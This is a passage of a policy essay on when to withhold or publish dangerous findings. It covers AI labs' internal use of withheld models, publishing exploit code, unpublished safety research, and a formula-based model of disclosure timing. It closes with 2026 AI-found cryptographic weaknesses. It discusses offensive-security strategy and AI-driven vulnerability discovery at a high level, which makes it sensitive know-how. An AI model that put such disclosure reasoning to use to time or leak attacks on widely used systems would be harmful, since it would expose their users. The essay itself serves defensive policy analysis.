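The essay is much more convincing about internal use. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Unreleased models also caused some of the year's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that the company had delayed training a recent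 model to improve security.

A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons should therefore be prepared to limit its own use too. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, went further and proposed that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but let everyone else do so. This would slow the leader but also help rivals catch up, and no company has an obvious reason to volunteer.

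A more practical reply is to give selected outsiders access to the model. The essay argues that this misses most of the benefits of a public release, because only wide use reveals what a model can do. That is probably right about the model's uses, but less so about how fast AI is improving. A few assessors with good access and the right to publish can tell the public a great deal about the pace of improvement.

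### Defenders outside the trusted group

Withholding research can also slow the defence it is supposed to help, because most defenders are outside any trusted group. Suppose the group protects 3% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, and publication would raise this to 10% by bringing in everyone else. After six months, 17% of the systems would be protected with withholding and 47% with publication, although publication would also have given attackers the research for those six months. The case for withholding then depends on how many of the unprotected systems attackers would have hit in that time.

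The usual way to reduce these costs is to release a guarded public version. Fable 5, one such version, restored most of what ordinary users had lost but much less of what excluded defenders had lost, because it blocked hacking tasks and a defender testing a network needs many of the same abilities as an attacker. A better way to help those defenders is to admit more people to the trusted group as soon as they can use the access, and to give everyone else the finished fixes.

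The Stimson Center adds that focusing on restricting access draws money and attention away from stronger defences. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the American agency for civilian cybersecurity. The cut would hurt, but there is little sign that restricting Mythos caused it, and a government can restrict a model and pay for patches at the same time. The concern is more persuasive when applied to officials' time, which is scarcer than money in a crisis. The Stimson Center does accept that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

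### Publishing working attacks

Security researchers face a sharper version of this problem. They have long argued about whether to publish a proof of concept, which is working code that exploits a flaw. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues for publishing it.

Defenders can learn more about an attack from working code than from a description of the flaw it exploits. They can run the code against their own systems to test their defences, and use it to write detection rules, which search network traffic or computer logs for signs of the attack. McKee says that AI can now produce such rules within seconds of being given the code. Skilled attackers will write their own exploits anyway, so secrecy mostly deprives defenders of information that the most dangerous attackers already have.

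McKee also describes a failure in December 2025, when attackers used public code for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used tool for building websites, to target more than 50 organisations within hours, before they could patch. A detection rule does nothing until somebody installs it. A company with a staffed security team might do so the same afternoon, but a small hospital might take weeks.

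McKee concedes that unskilled attackers can run public code they don't understand, but treats them as the lesser danger. These attackers fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", the group that publication helps most. This is a large concession if AI has made such attackers more common.

Publishing working code makes most sense when criminals are already exploiting the flaw, or when most users have installed the fix. It is most likely to fail when the code works without changes and the systems at risk are slow to update. In those cases, whoever found the flaw can release the detection rule and a harmless test first, and the exploit some weeks later. The rule may give a hint to skilled attackers, who need less help than others.

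### Safety research that stays inside companies

The case for delay hardly applies to research that makes AI safer, because hiding a defence usually gives defenders no extra time. Yet companies keep some of this work to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects accounts from current and former staff. Its author is confident that the practice exists but much less sure of the reasons.

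Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its work relevant to catastrophic risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse and political bias. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, under which teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

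Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The findings about Google's own models are embarrassing to the company, but they are also what customers and regulators most need to know.

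Some reasons for withholding research are good. A paper that shows how to defeat the safeguards on a public model makes misuse easier. Research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors can also make models more capable. A preliminary result may cause a false alarm. Very often nobody has time to write the paper. Hiding a safety method is much harder to defend when a company does it so that customers think only that company is safe, or because it finds the method too expensive and does not want anyone to ask why it isn't using it.

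Outsiders lose when a company withholds research. A competitor may release a model that the hidden method would have made safer. Academics may spend a year repeating work that a company has already finished, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a company is working on it. The author suggests roughly estimating the loss by comparing how many safety papers and other papers each laboratory publishes over time. An auditor's count of the finished projects that a company never published would be a better measure.

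Most of this is easy to remedy. Short, informal research notes take less effort than a full paper. If a result could also help rivals build stronger models, the laboratory can share it through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. From what the Forum has made public, the agreement does not seem to cover methods for making models safer, which are the kind of result competitors could use.

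### When safety is not the only motive

Secrecy can also serve profit and publicity, or hide a shortage of computers. A warning that a product is too powerful to sell is certainly good advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with those who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and points out that the company released Fable only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. The timing is weak evidence of bad faith, because Fable came with safeguards against the abilities that had worried the company.

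Anthropic might have kept most customers waiting for some of those months whatever it thought about security, because it was short of computing power. Before announcing Mythos, the company accidentally published a draft blog post that described the model as very expensive to run and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The Information also reported that the company's servers were failing to keep up with demand. If a shortage did hold back the release, the safety decision caused only part of the delay and cost the company less than it appears to have.

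Mixed motives don't make a safety reason false, but they affect when the silence will end. A shortage of chips ends when the chips arrive, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws. A finder that wants outsiders to believe its safety reason could show them:

1. A dated note, written before the decision, that names the harm, the people it wants to delay and the event that will end the delay. If the note is sensitive, the finder can publish a hash of it now and the text later.
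2. A comparison between the withheld model and the best public one, repeated by an outside assessor.
3. How many customers it could have served at the time, and at what price.
4. Who kept access, including its own staff, and which safeguards applied to them.
5. A list of everything it has withheld and why, which an auditor can read in confidence. If the list is full of results that merely embarrass the company, the auditor will notice.
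6. A statement from any outside reviewer about what the finder removed from the review.

METR already publishes statements of this last kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In its November assessment of Anthropic, which was much more heavily redacted, METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust.

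## Calculating whether to withhold and for how long

A finder that has estimated its likely delay, what defenders could do with it and what would be lost with each month of waiting must still choose a publication date. Economists studied a narrower version of this decision long before AI models could find software flaws in bulk. They asked how long a flaw should stay secret under coordinated disclosure while the vendor prepares a patch.

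### How deadlines affect defenders

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model disclosure as a game between a vendor and a social planner, such as a public body that coordinates disclosure. The planner sets a protected period, after which it publishes the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. Vendors typically patch later than would be best for society, because they pay for faster work while their customers suffer most of the attacks. The planner should therefore shorten the period to push the vendor to patch sooner. A longer period does not always lead to a better patch. The planner can shorten the period further if some users have a work-around, such as switching off the faulty feature, although their doing so can leave other users worse off.

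If this is right, the length of the silence affects how quickly defenders work as well as how long they have. The evidence mostly supports it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) concluded in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that public disclosure makes vendors patch sooner. But when the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that the team had released, the raw curves seemed to show the opposite. One possible reason is that flaws made public early differ in severity from those disclosed privately to vendors, and raw curves don't correct for that difference.

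A cleaner test came from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. In August 2010 it announced that it would start publishing flaws after six months. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared 56 flaws reported six to nine months before the announcement with 81 reported in the three months after it. The share that took longer than six months fell from 51.8% to 25.9%, but the number announced without a patch rose from 1 to 12.

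If vendors patch a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, those figures correspond to monthly rates of about 11% before the deadline and 23% after it. McQueen and colleagues had no comparison group, so something else that changed in the same months may explain the increase, but a deadline that doubles the speed of repair would be worth a great deal.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day deadline for fixes throughout the period that Schoen (2022) studied. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. This is weaker evidence about deadlines, because every flaw had one, which left no comparison group, the samples were small, and the team kept changing what it examined.

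Project Zero and Anthropic both decided in November 2026 to shorten their disclosure deadlines. According to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both organisations gave as their main reason that attackers are now more likely to find a flaw before disclosure.

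Project Zero did not go straight to a 30-day deadline because vendors objected that flaws would become public while vendors were still improving their process for fixing them. They also argued that engineers might fix flaws reported by Project Zero before worse ones from other sources, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.

### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and comes from no published study. It uses five inputs:

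- *H* is the harm per month if attackers have the result and no system is protected.
- *c* is the cost of each month of waiting, in the same units as *H*.
- *w* is the private defence rate, the share of still-exposed systems that defenders protect each month while the finder withholds the result.
- *p* is the public defence rate, the same share after publication.
- *r* is the rediscovery rate, the chance per month that someone else gets the result.

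Here *D* is the number of months the finder will wait before publishing, unless something makes it publish sooner. An earlier formula used *D* for the added delay.

Suppose first that the finder publishes at once. Attackers have the result from the first day, and after *t* months a share e^(−*pt*) of systems is still exposed. Adding up the harm over all future months gives

*H*/*p*.

With *H* = 100 and *p* = 0.2, publishing at once causes 500 units of harm.

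If the finder waits *D* months and no attacker gets the result in that time, private defence reduces the exposed share to e^(−*wD*), and the harm after publication falls to (*H*/*p*)e^(−*wD*). The delay causes a loss of *cD*.

What remains is the chance that somebody else gets the result first. The best date depends heavily on whether the finder would know.

### If the finder would notice a rediscovery

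Suppose the finder would learn of any rediscovery at once and respond by publishing, so that attackers never have the result while most defenders are ignorant of it. Another month of silence then costs *c* and reduces later harm by (*Hw*/*p*)e^(−*wD*). That saving shrinks as fewer systems remain to be protected. The finder should stop when the two are equal, which gives

*D* = (1/*w*) ln(*Hw*/(*cp*)).

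If *Hw*/*p* is less than *c*, even the first month of silence costs more than it saves, and the finder should publish immediately.

The rediscovery rate does not appear in this formula. A finder that is still silent after ten months knows that nobody else has the result, so its choice about the eleventh month is the same as if it had no rivals. But a higher *r* makes it more likely that a rival will end the silence early, and this lowers the expected gain over publishing at once:

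(*Hw*/*p*) × (1 − e^(−(*w*+*r*)*D*))/(*w* + *r*) − *c* × (1 − e^(−*rD*))/*r*.

If *w* = 0.1, *c* = 5 and *r* = 1/6 (the rate for four rivals who would each need two years on average), the finder should plan to publish after 23 months, and its expected net gain is about 158. With no rivals, the date would be the same but the gain would be 335. There is a 98% chance that somebody else gets the result before then, and the silence lasts just under six months on average.

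### If rediscovery goes unnoticed

Criminals who find a security flaw do not usually announce it. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, warns in its guide that any agreed disclosure date may have to change, because attackers are not bound by it.

If the finder would not notice, the chance that an attacker already has the result after *D* months is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rD*).

The total expected loss is now the sum of the loss from waiting, the harm attackers do while the research is withheld, and the harm after publication.

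*cD* + ∫₀^*D* *H*e^(−*wt*)(1 − e^(−*rt*)) d*t* + (*H*/*p*)e^(−*wD*)

Another month of silence adds *c*, plus *H*e^(−*wD*)*q* for attacks that the finder knows nothing about. It saves *H*e^(−*wD*)(*w*/*p*) in later harm, as before. The finder should therefore stop when

*H*e^(−*wD*)(*w*/*p* − *q*) = *c*.

Even if waiting does no other harm, the finder should publish once *q* reaches *w*/*p*. For example, if private defenders work half as fast as the public would, the finder should publish by the time there is a 50% chance that attackers have the result.

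With the same inputs as before, the finder should now publish after about 3.4 months instead of 23, and its expected net gain falls from 158 to about 62. If waiting had no downside of its own, the finder should publish after 4.2 months. Under that same assumption, it should publish after 2.1 months if the average time to rediscovery halves to three months, or after 1.7 months if that time stays at six months but private defence runs at a quarter of the public rate.

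A finder that is wrong about which case it is in can lose a lot:

| Planned silence | Net gain if the finder would notice | Net gain if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 98 | 62 |
| 23 months | 158 | −191 |

If rediscovery goes unnoticed, withholding for more than about nine months does more harm than publishing on the first day. A finder that does not know whether rediscovery would be noticed should therefore plan for the shorter delay, which does fairly well in both cases.

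Most finders are somewhere in between, and better monitoring lets them wait longer. If the finder in the example had a 50% chance of noticing the first rediscovery as it happened, it should publish after 5.3 months. With a 90% chance, it could wait 11 months.

Both disclosure policies already distinguish the two cases. Anthropic normally allows 30 or 45 days under its new timetable, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Silvanovich also makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are using or that somebody else has made public. The ordinary deadline limits the danger from attackers nobody has noticed.

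For free waiting, the second stopping rule simplifies to

*D* = (1/*r*) ln(1/(1 − *w*/*p*)),

so if *r* triples and nothing else changes, the best date comes three times sooner. A cut from 90 days to 30 is the right response to a threefold rise in rediscovery. Neither organisation gives a figure for the rise, so outsiders can't tell whether the cut is too large or too small.

An older model with a different structure supports the same conclusion. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, users and a hacker, in which publishing a flaw can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. When searching is easy, *r* is high, and AI has made searching much easier.

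### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the case where rediscovery goes unnoticed. Before any change, the date is 3.4 months and the net gain is 62.

| Input | Date if halved | Gain if halved | Date if doubled | Gain if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm, *H* | 2.8 months | 24 | 3.7 months | 143 |
| Monthly cost, *c* | 3.7 months | 71 | 2.8 months | 47 |
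| Rediscovery rate, *r* | 6.3 months | 108 | 1.7 months | 34 |
| Private defence rate, *w* | 1.3 months | 12 | 8.2 months | 218 |
| Public defence rate, *p* | 11.2 months | 300 | 1.3 months | 12 |

The two defence rates have the largest effect on the best date, followed by the rediscovery rate. If private defenders work at half the expected speed, the gain nearly disappears, and any substantial cost of setting up the secrecy would cancel what remains. Such one-time costs do not change the best date, but the finder should publish at once if they exceed the expected gain.

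The Zero Day Initiative's deadline seems to have roughly doubled *w*, though for the release of patches and not their installation. So a finder may gain more by announcing a firm date than by choosing exactly the right one. The deadline will hurry vendors only if they believe it, and they will stop believing it if the finder grants an extension whenever a patch is late.

The public defence rate is easy to overestimate, because publication does not always make defenders move faster. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* describes research involving the Cyentia Institute that found published exploit code made attacks easier and more common, but found little evidence that it led to faster repairs. If publication does not speed up the defence at all, *w* equals *p*, and *q* can never quite reach *w*/*p*. Only the harm caused by waiting can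 then justify publishing. The finding is about working exploit code, though, and a description that comes with a patch may well do more for defenders.

The monthly harm has little effect on how long to wait if the finder would not notice a rediscovery. If the result in the example were ten times as dangerous, the finder should wait 4.1 months instead of 3.4, and no level of danger would justify waiting longer than 4.2 months. If the finder would notice a rediscovery, the same tenfold increase doubles the wait from 23 months to 46. The finder should therefore withhold a very dangerous result for a long time only if they can tell when somebody else has it.

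The two new policies differ on deadlines for severe flaws. Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws than for minor ones, while Silvanovich gives the same time for both, arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. If that is true, the model supports Silvanovich's policy. Anthropic's policy makes more sense if attackers search harder for severe flaws, or if a short deadline gets maintainers to fix those flaws first.

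### A more detailed model of an AI release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of disclosure to access to a whole AI model. In the paper's scenario, a laboratory decides how many weeks to give defenders a new model before releasing it to everybody. The defender and the attacker each attempt one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out an exploit from the shipped patch. Each side's chance of completing a step depends on which generation of model it has.

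If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, and a sequence of steps takes the sum of those times. Using the paper's probabilities for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks to build an exploit and a defender needs about ten to ship a patch, so the attacker usually finishes first when both have the model. An attacker limited to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, so giving defenders the new model first lets them finish sooner than the attacker on average.

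The simulations show the same thing. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's total losses. Giving only the defender Mythos Preview reduced the frequency to 0.26 and cut the defender's losses by more than a quarter. When Landolt and colleagues varied the probabilities at random within their estimated ranges, some period of early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the pair of models compared.

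The best length is much less certain. It was 12 weeks when the two sides fought over one flaw and 24 weeks when they fought over two. Both figures assume that a week of delay does 5% as much harm as a week of exploiting a fully exposed flaw, the same ratio of *c* to *H* as in the example above. Landolt and colleagues could not base this percentage on public data, and they warn against reading the result as a precise duration. The success probabilities are also uncertain, because five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated them from test results.

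A bigger problem is that the paper's model assumes the attacker cannot get an equally good AI system until the laboratory releases its own, and that the defender works as fast during early access as it would after a public release. In the simple model, this means *r* is zero for the AI system itself and *w* equals *p*, both of which favour waiting. In reality, attackers had a comparable open-weight model after about five months, and most defenders never had early access. The paper makes a good case for giving defenders a model first, but a weak case for a 24-week head start.

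Its analysis of the inputs is more useful. The attacker's success and the defender's losses depended most on how quickly the defender could test and write patches. The defence rates also have the most weight in the simple model, and the two models share few other assumptions.

### Where the simple model fails

Some defences protect nobody until they are complete, whereas the simple model assumes that every bit of defensive work protects somebody. Suppose a repair takes six months and protects everybody, but only once it is finished, and publication would not speed it up. With the other inputs unchanged and rediscovery unnoticed, publishing at once causes 600 units of harm. Publishing after 3.4 months brings the total loss to about 360, and waiting until the repair is finished brings it to about 250. A finder that measured *w* in the third month would get zero and might wrongly conclude that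 withholding had no benefit.

The model also assumes that the danger lasts until defenders remove it. If the danger has its own end date, delay can help even when nobody builds a defence. Suppose the vulnerable equipment is due to be switched off in three months and private defence protects nothing in the meantime. Publishing at once causes about 226 units of harm. Staying silent for the three months causes about 64 from attackers who find the weakness themselves, plus 15 from the delay itself.

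Some costs grow while research is withheld, such as the harm from a widening gap between what insiders and the public know. If *c* starts at 5 and rises by 2 each month, the best delay falls from 23 months to 8.3 if the finder would notice a rediscovery, and from 3.4 to 2.7 if it would not. Rising costs therefore matter most to finders with good monitoring, since the others should stop withholding early anyway.

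Private defence may not keep up a constant rate either. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes repair as a queue with limited capacity, in which overload makes the sorting of reports worse. If flaws arrive faster than an organisation can fix them, the number of exposed systems grows. Project Glasswing's reports outpaced maintainers' patches, and publication would not have created more maintainers, so in a case like this *p* may be no better than *w*.

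Telling defenders about a withheld result can also raise the rediscovery rate, because any of them might start a rumour about it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. Suppose that telling more defenders doubles *r* in the example. The net gain still rises from 62 to 83 if this also raises *w* by half, but it falls to 51 if *w* rises by only a fifth.

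A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. In the open-source browsers that Schoen examined, developers took about nine days on average to put a fix into the public code and another 37 to release it to users. Anyone could read the fix during those 37 days. Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears. For software of this kind, the finder should treat the date of the first public patch as the date of publication, regardless of when it plans to announce the flaw.

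Rare catastrophes cause two further problems. The model treats a 1% monthly chance of 10,000 units of harm as equal to a steady 100 units a month, although most people would give up more to avoid the catastrophe. The finder can allow for this by increasing *H*, but if the finder would not notice a rediscovery, the increase makes the best date less than a month later. The danger also may not fall in proportion to the number of protected systems. Someone who wants to order dangerous DNA needs only one company that does not screen its orders, so protecting 90% of companies may reduce the danger by much less than 90%. If so, a measured *w* will make the defence look far more effective than it is.

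### Choosing a date from uncertain numbers

Estimates of these inputs are always uncertain by more than 10%, and often by more than a factor of two. Choosing the date that is best for the most likely values is a mistake, because withholding for too long is usually worse than ending the delay too early.

The earlier estimate for a training method gave average waits of 1.8, 5.4 and 10.7 months before someone else finds the method. The table gives the net gain from withholding compared with publishing at once, assuming that these three averages are equally likely, that rediscovery goes unnoticed and that the other inputs are the same as in the example.

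| Planned silence | 1.8-month wait | 5.4-month wait | 10.7-month wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21 | 34 | 38 | 31 |
| 2.5 months | 0 | 56 | 75 | 44 |
| 4 months | −43 | 54 | 94 | 35 |
| 6 months | −106 | 32 | 99 | 8 |

If the finder were sure of the middle estimate, it should publish after 3.1 months. Given all three estimates, it does best to publish after about two and a half months. Waiting six months instead gains another 24 units if rivals are slow, but loses 106 if they are fast.

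The finder should work out whether it would notice a rediscovery before refining any of the numbers, because in the example this changes the length of the delay by a factor of nearly seven. That depends on what attackers would do with the result. Attacks that use a withheld exploit leave traces in victims' computer logs, which a security company might recognise. If a criminal group has copied a training method, the finder sees no similar traces until the group uses the finished model.

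To estimate the ratio *w*/*p*, the finder can measure *w* within a few weeks by counting the systems that defenders have protected. It cannot observe *p* before it publishes, so it has to estimate *p* from how quickly users protected themselves after similar announcements. If rediscovery would go unnoticed, even a rough ratio gives an upper limit on how long to withhold. The limit is the average time to rediscovery multiplied by 0.29 if private defence is a quarter as fast as public defence, 0.69 if half as fast, and 1.39 if three-quarters as fast. With an average of 5.4 months, the limits are 1.6, 3.7 and 7.5 months.

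To improve its estimate of *r*, the finder can ask a few people who have not seen the result to look for it with public tools. If they find it in two weeks, somebody else could too. This test probably gives too low a rate if the searchers don't know where to look and rivals do, and too high a rate if the finder has told them there is something to find.

The finder can estimate *H* last, because a rough figure is enough. Some delay is worthwhile whenever *H* is greater than *cp*/*w*, which is 10 in the example. If rediscovery would go unnoticed, the best time to publish is between 2.8 and 4.1 months for any *H* from 50 to 1,000. Two advisers whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 20 could therefore still agree to publish in about three months.

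## Deciding what to reveal, to whom and when

A finder that plans to publish in three months can still reveal something before then. A hospital that hears of a weakness in its encryption can start planning a replacement without knowing how the attack works. But rivals who hear the same warning learn that there is something to find, so each extra detail helps defenders prepare while probably shortening the time they have.

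| What the finder releases | Who gains time | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The finder alone | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| Private warnings to people who can fix the problem | Those people | Nothing at first, but any recipient may leak it |
| A public announcement that a problem exists | Anyone who can prepare without details | That a search will probably succeed |
| The finding without the method | Owners of the affected systems | Where to look |
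| Everything | Nobody, because the delay is over | How to do it |

Telling no one makes sense when whoever found the problem can fix it alone, or needs a few days to check the result. It is a poor choice once the fix depends on anyone else.

Private warnings work best when few people have to act. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a given month, the chance of a leak that month is 5% with five recipients and 39% with fifty. If a finder had to warn fifty organisations, the secret would probably leak within two months.

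A public announcement reaches defenders the finder would not have thought to warn. It helps most when defenders already have a safe alternative and only need a reason to adopt it. Publishing the finding without the method also lets them decide which systems to repair first. The researchers who tested DNA-screening software took this approach when they kept their riskiest data behind an access check.

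### Proving a result without publishing it

Finders publish early partly because they fear that somebody else will get the credit. A time-stamped private deposit reduces that fear. The finder either gives a sealed copy of the result to somebody who records the date or publishes a hash of the result, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

The finder should add a long random number to the text before computing the hash. Otherwise anyone could guess a short statement, such as the name of a weak algorithm, and check the guess by hashing it. When the delay ends, the finder publishes the text and the number together. This proves that the finder had the text by the date of the hash, but not that the text is correct. Nor does it stop a rival from publishing first and getting most of the attention.

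A finder that has broken an encryption system can also prove that the attack works without revealing the method. A referee creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret, and gives the finder only the public one. The finder proves the attack works by returning the secret key. It should do this in private, because rivals would learn from a public demonstration that the attack is practical.

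### HAWK, published in full

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that a Claude Mythos model had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove who produced a document or a piece of software. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but it was far along in the evaluation for a future standard (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*).

The attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. A key meant to take 2^128 steps to recover would now take about 2^64. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to adopt it. Anthropic's code took a few hours to break a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge.

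Publishing everything about the attack on HAWK at once was right. HAWK had no users, so withholding the result would have protected nobody, and it could have done harm if the evaluators had gone on to approve the scheme. Others might also have found the attack soon, since, as Green notes, it extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics.

### The lattice papers

The decision was harder in November, when the findings concerned cryptography that people use or are about to use. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key, and it also provides digital signatures. Most of the internet relies on two older families, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so in 2024 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released its first post-quantum standards, which should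 resist such a machine. Several rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Anthropic published its lattice results after outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld a separate set of findings about cryptography already in use.

| Date (2026) | Event | Findings concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic gives its lattice results to outside cryptographers | Lattice |
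| 28–29 November | Rumours spread, and the reviewers' group becomes public | Unclear at the time |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its papers and the reviewers publish an assessment | Lattice |
| 2 December | US agencies reveal that AI companies have reported weaknesses | Withheld |
| 3 December | NIST backs its post-quantum standards and urges a faster switch | Mainly lattice |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Withheld |

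The reviewers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break in encryption and warn those it affects. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group and then clarified that it did not belong to the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, points out that CIRG did not specify on its website how it would choose incidents, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority.

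In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the reviewers explain why the lattice results were safe to publish. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that attacks lattices built from *k* components of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, its running time grows as

*n*^(O(log *n*)),

which is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. Leaving out constants, *n*^(log₂ *n*) equals 2^((log₂ *n*)²). If *n* rises from 256 to 65,536, the number of steps rises from 2^64 to 2^256, whereas an attack that needs 2^*n* steps would go from 2^256 to 2^65,536.

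But the constants are so large that, at the sizes NIST chose, the attack needs far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions. That makes it much worse than older attacks that are already hopeless. NIST's standards also keep *n* at 256 and add security by increasing *k*, so the slow growth in *n* does not apply to them directly. The reviewers expect somebody to improve the attack soon but don't know whether any improvement will make it practical.

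They advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, to use the highest security level each application can support and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. They also asked AI laboratories to publish what they had tried and failed to break, and how hard they had tried. Defenders can use a list of these failures to decide which systems to switch to. The list also gives rivals some help, because they can skip the attacks that failed.

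### How the review leaked

The secret leaked before the two-week review was over. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) summarises an account by Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out roughly 26 results from an unreleased model. The company planned to publish on 25 November, moved the date to 27 November because of Thanksgiving, and published four papers on 30 November. Drake blamed the leaks on carelessness, saying that there were too many reviewers and that they had used Slack, an ordinary workplace chat service, instead of an encrypted messenger.

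The leaked rumours were much more frightening than the truth. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be 'Nothingburger' in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a post warning of "apocalyptic" results if rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers proved true. Such a method would break RSA. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had to reassure its customers that it knew of no immediate practical threat. On the day the papers came out, Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, reminded readers that even a result that shocks cryptographers can be a long way from breaking anyone's messages.

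Anthropic could have ended the factoring rumour with a sentence, but a finder that denies every false rumour will confirm a true one when it stays silent. If Anthropic already had the other findings, a denial that was accurate about the lattice papers, which brought two days of relief, could also have misled people about the weaknesses it was withholding.

### The weaknesses that stayed secret

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

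The agencies did not name the weak algorithms, but the NSA's guidance gave outsiders many clues. In it, the NSA told operators to look for methods it had not approved. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA's examples, which include using any elliptic curve other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, for two common purposes. The NSA still allowed RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits as a stopgap.

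Within two days, experts were drawing conclusions. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steve Bellovin of Columbia University inferred that an AI system had probably found an attack good enough to threaten some elliptic curves, and that nobody had made progress on factoring. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thought the attack might work against 256-bit curves on ordinary computers. Schneier added to a later post that a reliable source had described one such curve, P-256, as broken in the cryptographers' sense.

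They may be wrong. Garrett notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. The NSA had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems either. But the agencies have still given rivals a good guess about where to start, without telling ordinary operators clearly what to do.

On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its new standards. It named no algorithms, and its statement of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work.

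OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said the weaknesses are mathematical, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Nobody has officially named the algorithms.

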